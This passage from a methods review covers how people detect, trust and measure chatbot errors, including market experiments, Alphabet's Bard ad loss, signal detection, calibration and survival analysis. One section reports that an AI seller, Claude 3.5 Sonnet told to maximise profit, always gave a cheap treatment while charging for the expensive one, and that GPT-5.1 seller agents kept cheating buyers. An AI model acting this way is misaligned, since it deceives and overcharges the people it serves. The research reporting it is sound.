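The group with full information handed over only 57.7% of decisions, even though they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of thirty. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. With ten cents at stake, some may have preferred to do the task themselves. If buyers behave like this outside the laboratory, a good product would get only part of the business it deserves, even if a certificate perfectly reported its accuracy.

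The learning result applies less well to the choice between two famous chatbots. The ten systems changed after every round, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it, and no system could earn a reputation. The setting is closer to choosing among unfamiliar AI tools in an app store. Real tools would also rarely be as bad as the poor systems here, which did much worse than a coin toss.

### AI sellers and liability

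*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports another set of experiments, which examined whether people would buy from an AI expert at all. Each buyer had either a big problem or a small one and couldn't tell which. An expensive treatment solved both, while a cheap one solved only small problems. The seller knew which problem the buyer had and could give the cheap treatment while charging for the expensive one.

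| Rule | Buyers who approached a human seller | Buyers who approached an AI seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44–50% |
| Seller must solve the problem | 78% | 77–78% |

The buyers who avoided the AI seller had good reason to. The seller, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was told to earn as much as possible for its owner. When no rule applied, it always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Human sellers were mostly honest.

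The liability rule removed buyers' extra reluctance to use an AI seller, but the experiment doesn't show that liability makes AI more accurate, because every seller had a perfect diagnosis and the rule forced them all to solve the problem. Courts can't guarantee that a chatbot will be right, so real liability has to work by making errors expensive, and it can do that only for errors that someone detects and can prove. *RealHarm* lists legal liability in just over 10% of its cases, but that figure doesn't show whether the businesses involved went on to use more accurate chatbots.

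AI agents may soon do some of the buying as well, and could in principle compare sellers more patiently than people do. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents play both sides of the same market for 16 rounds. The buyers focused on price and mostly overlooked the sellers' incentives to cheat. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had small and inconsistent effects, and cheating continued unless the researchers told the sellers to care about the buyers too. Each buyer had access only to its own history, so the simulations didn't test public reviews.

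### Alphabet's $100 billion loss

In one case, investors seem to have punished a chatbot's wrong answer at once. On Monday 6 February 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard and posted an advertisement in which Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) explains that the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on Wednesday, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

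The error in the advertisement was unusually easy to punish because it was public, anyone could check it, and it was clear whose product it came from. A wrong answer in a private chat has none of these features. Even so, two days passed before the report, and the advertisement had more than a million views by the time Reuters published its story on the falling shares.

Other news arrived at about the same time as the error. On Tuesday, Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's technology built in. On Wednesday morning, Google held an event but gave no details of how or when it would add Bard to its search engine. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, attribute the fall to both the error and the disappointing event, amid worry about Microsoft. Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% the same day. Alphabet's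 fell by another 4% on Thursday, taking the two-day loss to about $160 billion, according to KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?*. No method can separate the error's share of that loss from the effect of the other news, because the news arrived almost together.

Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, which may have little to do with accuracy. A mistake about a telescope is unlikely to have cost Google $100 billion by itself. Investors may have taken it as a sign that the company had rushed or was losing its lead in search. A company's shares could likewise rise after it made its chatbot less accurate, if the change saved money and users didn't notice.

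### Share prices after other AI failures

Event studies try to separate the effect of a piece of news on a share price from the general movement of the market. Researchers estimate the share's normal return for that day and subtract it from the actual return. If Alphabet falls by 7% on a day when a 1% fall would be normal, its *abnormal return* is −6%. That figure can still include the effect of other news about the company. Averaging over many events helps, because the effects of other news should partly cancel out.

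In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and fell more for small companies and in more recent years. They also fell more after failures of accuracy than after failures of safety, privacy or fairness. This is the best evidence here that investors care about wrong answers, though the study covers many kinds of AI services, not only chatbots.

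*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a far larger average loss of 21%, but that average covers only five American firms, so one very large loss could account for much of it. Share prices also vary more than usual around such events, and a statistical test that ignores this can overstate the certainty of a loss.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares which tend to rise with AI news outperform others especially strongly around major AI model releases. This shows which companies investors expect to profit from AI, regardless of whether the new models make fewer mistakes.

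Event studies also need a date on which the failure became public. If a chatbot gives thousands of people the same wrong answer and nobody reports it, the error never enters the sample or moves the share price.

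## How detection speed and calibration are measured

Most data on chatbot errors, like event studies, omit errors that nobody notices, because these leave no record. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors themselves, since they then know how many there are to find.

### Planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

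The catch rate depends on which errors the researchers plant. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy to catch that it couldn't separate good systems from bad ones, and the later sets had to be subtler. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the programming assistant Claude Code caught 61% of 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers when it followed a structured procedure, but 29% when it reviewed the papers freely. With the procedure, it caught 91% of numerical errors but only 27% of another type.

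Planted errors may also differ from those that arise naturally. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested a simple lookup program on numbers in papers written by AI agents. The program caught one of 13 errors that the agents had made on their own.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments and caught 66 errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning made 227 and caught 52. GPT-5.5 may have caught more because it is better at finding errors, or just because it objects more readily. False alarms are hard to count because the original papers contain mistakes too. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) notes that an apparent false alarm can be a real error that nobody planted. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used two samples: 316 flagged problems in published papers, checked by hand to see how many were real, and 90 mistakes planted in other papers to see how many the study's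 program caught.

### Ability and reluctance to object

Signal detection theory separates a reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from their readiness to object. It assumes that the reader objects whenever an answer seems wrong enough to pass some threshold. The *hit rate* H is the share of wrong answers the reader flags, which is the catch rate q. The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of right answers the reader flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, d', and bias, c:

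d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reader who flags right and wrong answers equally often has a d' of 0. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag answers.

| | Wrong answers flagged (H) | Right answers flagged (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
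| Ben | 30% | 6% | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Ben catches half as many errors as Ana, but he is almost as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If Ana became more reluctant and flagged only 6% of right answers, she would catch about 32% of the wrong ones. Ben mainly needs a reason to flag more answers. Someone with a d' near zero can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so they need more knowledge or a source to check.

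Language models can also be biased toward approving answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B whether its own answers to trivia questions were correct. It approved 98% of its correct answers but caught only 32% of its errors, despite a d' (a measure of how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones) of 1.67. When the researchers gave it wrong answers it had not written, d' rose to 2.57 for plausible answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones. A test with crude planted errors could therefore greatly overstate a checker's ability.

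The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that this was false for all three language models tested. When the assumption is false, d' can change even if only the threshold has moved. Small samples also cause trouble, because z has no finite value at 0%, so researchers often count zero false alarms as half of one. With this correction, Ana's d' would be 2.21 if she raised no false alarms on 20 right answers, and 2.58 if she raised none on 50.

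### Rates of reliance

Researchers calculate overreliance as the share of wrong answers that a person uses, and underreliance as the share of right answers that the person doesn't use. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the person uses 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The overreliance rate is 60% and the underreliance rate is 5%.

As with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the person might have given some of the same answers without the chatbot. To account for this, Bo and colleagues had people answer alone first and counted only the cases where that answer differed from the chatbot's advice. Suppose the person in the example had given 60 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones before seeing the advice.

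| | All answers | Only where the person first disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Underreliance | 4 of 80 (5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

Both columns describe the same behaviour, so comparing two experiments means little unless they count it the same way. Results also depend on the definition of "using" an answer. In Bo and colleagues' task with jars of beans and sweets, 80% of the estimates moved at least slightly towards the chatbot's advice, but only 33% moved almost all the way.

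Asking people for their own answer first also makes them think about the question. Bo and colleagues wanted this effect because they were studying people already engaged in a task. But many users turn to a chatbot before forming any view, and the method probably understates their overreliance.

Researchers can instead compare people who have a chatbot's help with people who don't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model got right, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it got wrong. The paper interprets the difference as overreliance. A clear drop below the unaided group's accuracy would be stronger evidence of overreliance, since even a careful person gains little from wrong advice.

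### Calibration curves and the Brier score

A *calibration curve* compares how sure people are with how often they are right. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, then plot each group's average confidence against the share of its answers that were right. If people are 90% sure of each of 50 answers and get 35 right, the point lies at 90% confidence and 70% accuracy. With perfect calibration, the two numbers are equal in every group. The *expected calibration error* is the average size of the gap between them, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

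The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. In the table, four readers judge the same 100 answers, 70 of which are right.

| How sure the reader is that an answer is right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 20 points | 0.25 |
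| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for the rest (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 |
| 100% for the same 60 answers, 70% for the rest | 18 points | 0.19 |

The reader who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers are wrong. The overconfident reader in the last row has a better Brier score because their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli criticizes calibration error for mixing this ability to discriminate with a general tendency towards confidence or caution.

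Overconfidence and underconfidence can be easy to correct when people can already tell the cases apart. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had people estimate the chance that images of blood cells showed cancer, then adjusted each person's estimates using images with known answers. When the average of nine adjusted estimates was between 29% and 43%, about 75% of those images showed cancerous cells. The researchers then fitted a simple formula that shifted the group averages upward. The share of cancer cells missed fell from about 55% to 9%, while the false alarm rate reached only about 3%.

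All these scores depend on what people report. As Biswas and colleagues warn, an unchanged report need not mean an unchanged belief.

### How long errors last

As with the Wikipedia hoaxes, averaging the delays of only the errors that people have found makes detection look faster than it is. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, also includes the errors that nobody has found yet. An error still unfound after two months is recorded as having a delay longer than two months, which statisticians call a *censored* observation.

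The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), which applies it to unrepaired software flaws, gives the formula

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to time t,

where S(t) is the share of errors still unfound, n is the number under observation at each step and d the number found. Suppose researchers follow 100 errors that appeared at different times, so that the study ends before some of them are two months old.

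| Month | Under observation | Found | Unfound when observation ended | Estimated share still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 80% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 64% |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 51% |

People found 34 of the 100 errors, after an average of about one month. This average understates detection time because it excludes the 66 errors they didn't find. If people keep finding a fifth of the remaining errors each month, they will take just over three months to find half of all errors. Counting those 66 as permanently undetected would overstate detection time, because researchers watched 30 of them for only a month.

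The method assumes that errors that drop out of observation early resemble those that remain. If newer errors are subtler and have the shortest follow-up, detection will look faster than it is.

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, applied survival analysis to 762 citations of retracted papers. By October 2024, editors had corrected 484 and left 278, one of which had lasted 6,107 days. The estimated median time to correction was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years, and ranged from 228 days in the physical sciences to 2,720 in the life sciences. If people find fewer than half of the errors during a study, there may be no median, as in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of software security rules. Researchers can then report the share of errors that remain after a fixed time.

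The result also depends on when timing starts. Shi and colleagues started timing once a paper had been withdrawn and Wikipedia cited it. By then a journal had detected the fault, so their figure of 1,344 days measures the delay in correcting it on Wikipedia. For a chatbot error, detection time should start when the answer appears on the screen.

A program called RetractionBot flags citations of withdrawn papers, but it can only flag those that are still uncorrected when it reaches them. Comparing flagged citations with unflagged ones would therefore make the program seem to slow correction down. Shi and colleagues avoided this *immortal time bias* by counting each citation as unflagged until the day the program flagged it. A study of warning labels that a company adds to month-old chatbot answers would likewise need to count each answer as unlabeled until the day it was labeled.

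Sometimes a new model removes an error before anyone notices it. Researchers estimating how quickly people detect errors while they exist can stop following the error at that point. If they want to know what share of errors people ever detect, they have to treat the removal as a separate outcome. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) shows how much confusing the two methods can distort results. Its initial analysis kept some rewritten lines of code under observation after they no longer existed, which made old import and export statements seem about half as likely as other lines to be removed. The effect was no longer significant once the mistake was fixed.

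### Estimating errors that nobody found

The overlap between two independent checkers' findings can be used to estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The first checker found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If the first checker also found 75% of all errors, the total is 30 / 0.75 = 40. Together the checkers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so they both missed about four.

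Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces this estimate to the mathematician George Pólya. If two checkers find a and b errors, and c of those errors are found by both, the total is approximately ab/c. Another version, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1, gives 39.8 here and still works when the checkers find no errors in common. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives that version and describes how engineers have used such methods to estimate the defects left after software inspections.

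The figure of four is rough. The usual formula for its uncertainty gives a plausible range for the total from the 36 already seen to about 45. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors.

A blind spot shared by both checkers distorts the estimate more than a small sample does. Suppose the text contains 60 errors, and 20 of them are invisible to both checkers because neither has access to a source. Working independently on the other 40, they again find 30 and 24, with 18 in common. The estimate is still 40, which implies that four errors remain unfound, when 24 do. High overlap normally suggests that the checkers have found most of the errors, but it also occurs when both notice only the easy ones. Two AI systems that both missed Litvak's seven omissions would have this problem,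 and adding a third system with the same weakness wouldn't help.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If six of the first checker's 30 findings were mistaken, and none of those six was on the second checker's list, each checker would have 24 correct findings, with 18 in common. Removing the six false alarms would lower the estimated total from 40 to 32.

### What field data leave out

Field data come from real use, but each source includes some errors more readily than others.

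Conversation logs record only what people typed, so they miss anyone who noticed an error and said nothing. Huang found that 20.5% of users who replied to a clear disagreement from the chatbot objected to it. In a smaller sample that also included people who left without replying, 14% objected. The model used to label the messages was also conservative, identifying only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public collection.

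An **audit's** error rate applies only to the questions the auditors chose. If they pick suspicious answers, they learn how a chatbot fails but not how often. *Eval-Pair Matrix* makes this distinction about its own review of 88 selected cases.

Incident databases, like Charlotin's court database, contain only errors that somebody noticed. Researchers also have to decide what each incident shows. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used a language model to sort incidents by whether people had trusted an AI system without adequate checks. This helps to describe overreliance, but it can't show how often overreliance happens, because the data leave out uses that led to no incident.

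Before-and-after comparisons don't separate the effect of a company's action from other causes of change. If a company adds a warning after an unusually bad week, complaints would probably have fallen the next week anyway, and the company may also have changed the model. Giving the warning to a random half of users avoids both problems, as long as the company follows the two groups long enough to see whether the effect lasts. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising AI agents checked more carefully after a visible failure, but the effect appeared to be short-lived.

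### When errors are rare

In several experiments on chatbot answers, about half of the answers were wrong. Better chatbots make far fewer errors, and people may look for errors differently when they are rare. The closest large body of research is on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the standard laboratory task includes a target half the time, but only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it.

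People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a baggage-screening experiment in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d') did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger increases in reluctance, so selective publication may have inflated that average.

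If readers of chatbot answers behave the same way, Ana might catch 60% of errors when half the answers are wrong but only about 30% when few are. Some reluctance to object is sensible when errors are rare. If 5% of answers were wrong and Ana wanted only to minimize wrong judgments, she should flag fewer than 2% of the errors, because almost any further objection would be a false alarm. She should object more often if missing an error is worse than questioning a right answer.

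Adding readers may not solve the problem. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells, which appeared in 10% of the images. Individual students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more, because the cells were so rare that all the students were reluctant to report one. Flagging an image whenever any one student reported cancer would catch more of the cells but raise more false alarms.

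These results are harder to apply to chatbots because they depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned the result after every trial, perhaps because they were constantly reminded that targets were rare. Without feedback, the shift was smaller, and in some sorting tasks it reversed, with people starting to count doubtful examples as clear ones became scarce. Most chatbot users get little feedback, so their drop in detection may be smaller than in many search experiments.

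The tendency to miss rare targets probably persists without feedback. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people no feedback and still found more misses when targets appeared in 10% of displays than in 50%. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. Someone reading a long run of good chatbot answers could easily lose attention in the same way.

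Other features of chatbot experiments may understate detection. Researchers often choose errors that look plausible, and participants may have only minutes to spot them. Outside the laboratory, a user can return to an answer the next day, show it to a colleague or discover the error on arriving at a closed station. Unlike a weapon in an X-ray, a false date looks no different from a true one, so rarity can reduce detection only of errors that the reader could have recognised or checked.

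No fixed factor converts the catch rate from an experiment where half the answers are wrong into the catch rate for ordinary use. Researchers could measure the catch rate with 50%, 10% and 2% of answers wrong, though at 2% they would need 25 times as many answers as at 50% to get the same number of errors.

### Whether simulated users can replace people

A language model playing a user could supply those extra readings cheaply, but Huang's main simulator, an OpenAI model, reacted mostly to the chatbot's errors, while real users reacted mostly to its disagreement. Overall, the simulator objected 27.1% of the time both when the chatbot had agreed and when it had disagreed.

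Some other models came closer to the real pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 objected in 43% of cases after disagreement and 24% without it, compared with 21% and 9% for the real users in the same conversations. Showing the OpenAI model examples of real replies brought its overall rate closer to the human one, but it still didn't respond to disagreement as people do. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown helped somewhat, but it still corrected many errors that real users let pass.

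These simulators would give a misleading catch rate, because they often recognise errors that the person they are imitating would believe. They also don't become less attentive after a hundred good answers, or discover an error by suffering its consequences. They are useful for testing how a chatbot responds to objections, and for finding faults in a study before people take part. Before using them to estimate human detection, a researcher would have to show that they match people on the same kind of task, at the same error rate.

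### A design for measuring detection delay

A study of detection delay in real use should follow errors that chatbots make on their own, because planting extra errors would change how carefully people look. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabelled images but raised their share among the images with feedback from 20% to 50%. People then missed fewer of the unlabelled cancer cells but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar effect from bursts of frequent targets with feedback.

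Researchers could recruit 4,000 regular chatbot users from a representative panel and, with their consent, record their conversations. They would randomly select ten factual answers per person, or 40,000 in total. If 4% were wrong, the sample would contain about 1,600 errors. Checking all the answers at ten minutes each would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. Many people would refuse the recording software, as they did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, so a short survey should compare those who refuse with those who take part.

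Fact-checkers would check each answer for errors within a day, without seeing what the user did next. A second checker would independently recheck a tenth of the answers to estimate how many errors the first had missed. Because both could miss the same errors, they should use different sources where possible.

Researchers would measure detection time from when the answer appeared. They would ask the user about each wrong answer only once, after one day, one week, one month or three months, chosen at random, because asking repeatedly would prompt people to check. With 400 errors at each interval, the estimated share detected would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The user would say whether the answer was right, how sure they were and whether they had used it. If they thought it was wrong, they would also say what the mistake was and how they knew. A general suspicion would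 not count as detection.

**False alarms and calibration.** Researchers would also select 1,600 correct answers and ask users the same questions about them. Responses to the wrong and correct answers together would provide false-alarm rates, d', c, both reliance rates and calibration scores. Few people would get more than one or two questions, so they would be unlikely to notice that half of the selected answers were wrong. Researchers could question some participants only at the end to test whether the questions themselves make people more careful.

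Chatbot conversations often contain other people's private details, so participants should be able to delete a conversation before any researcher reads it. These deletions will remove some of the most sensitive errors from the sample. Participants would also have to agree in advance that researchers may wait up to three months before telling them about a harmless error.

If a wrong answer could injure someone or cost them a lot of money, the researchers would have to tell the user at once. They can treat such a case as an incomplete observation in a survival analysis, but they can't assume that dangerous errors would otherwise have lasted as long as harmless ones. They should therefore report dangerous errors separately, and could measure their detection only up to the point where they stepped in.
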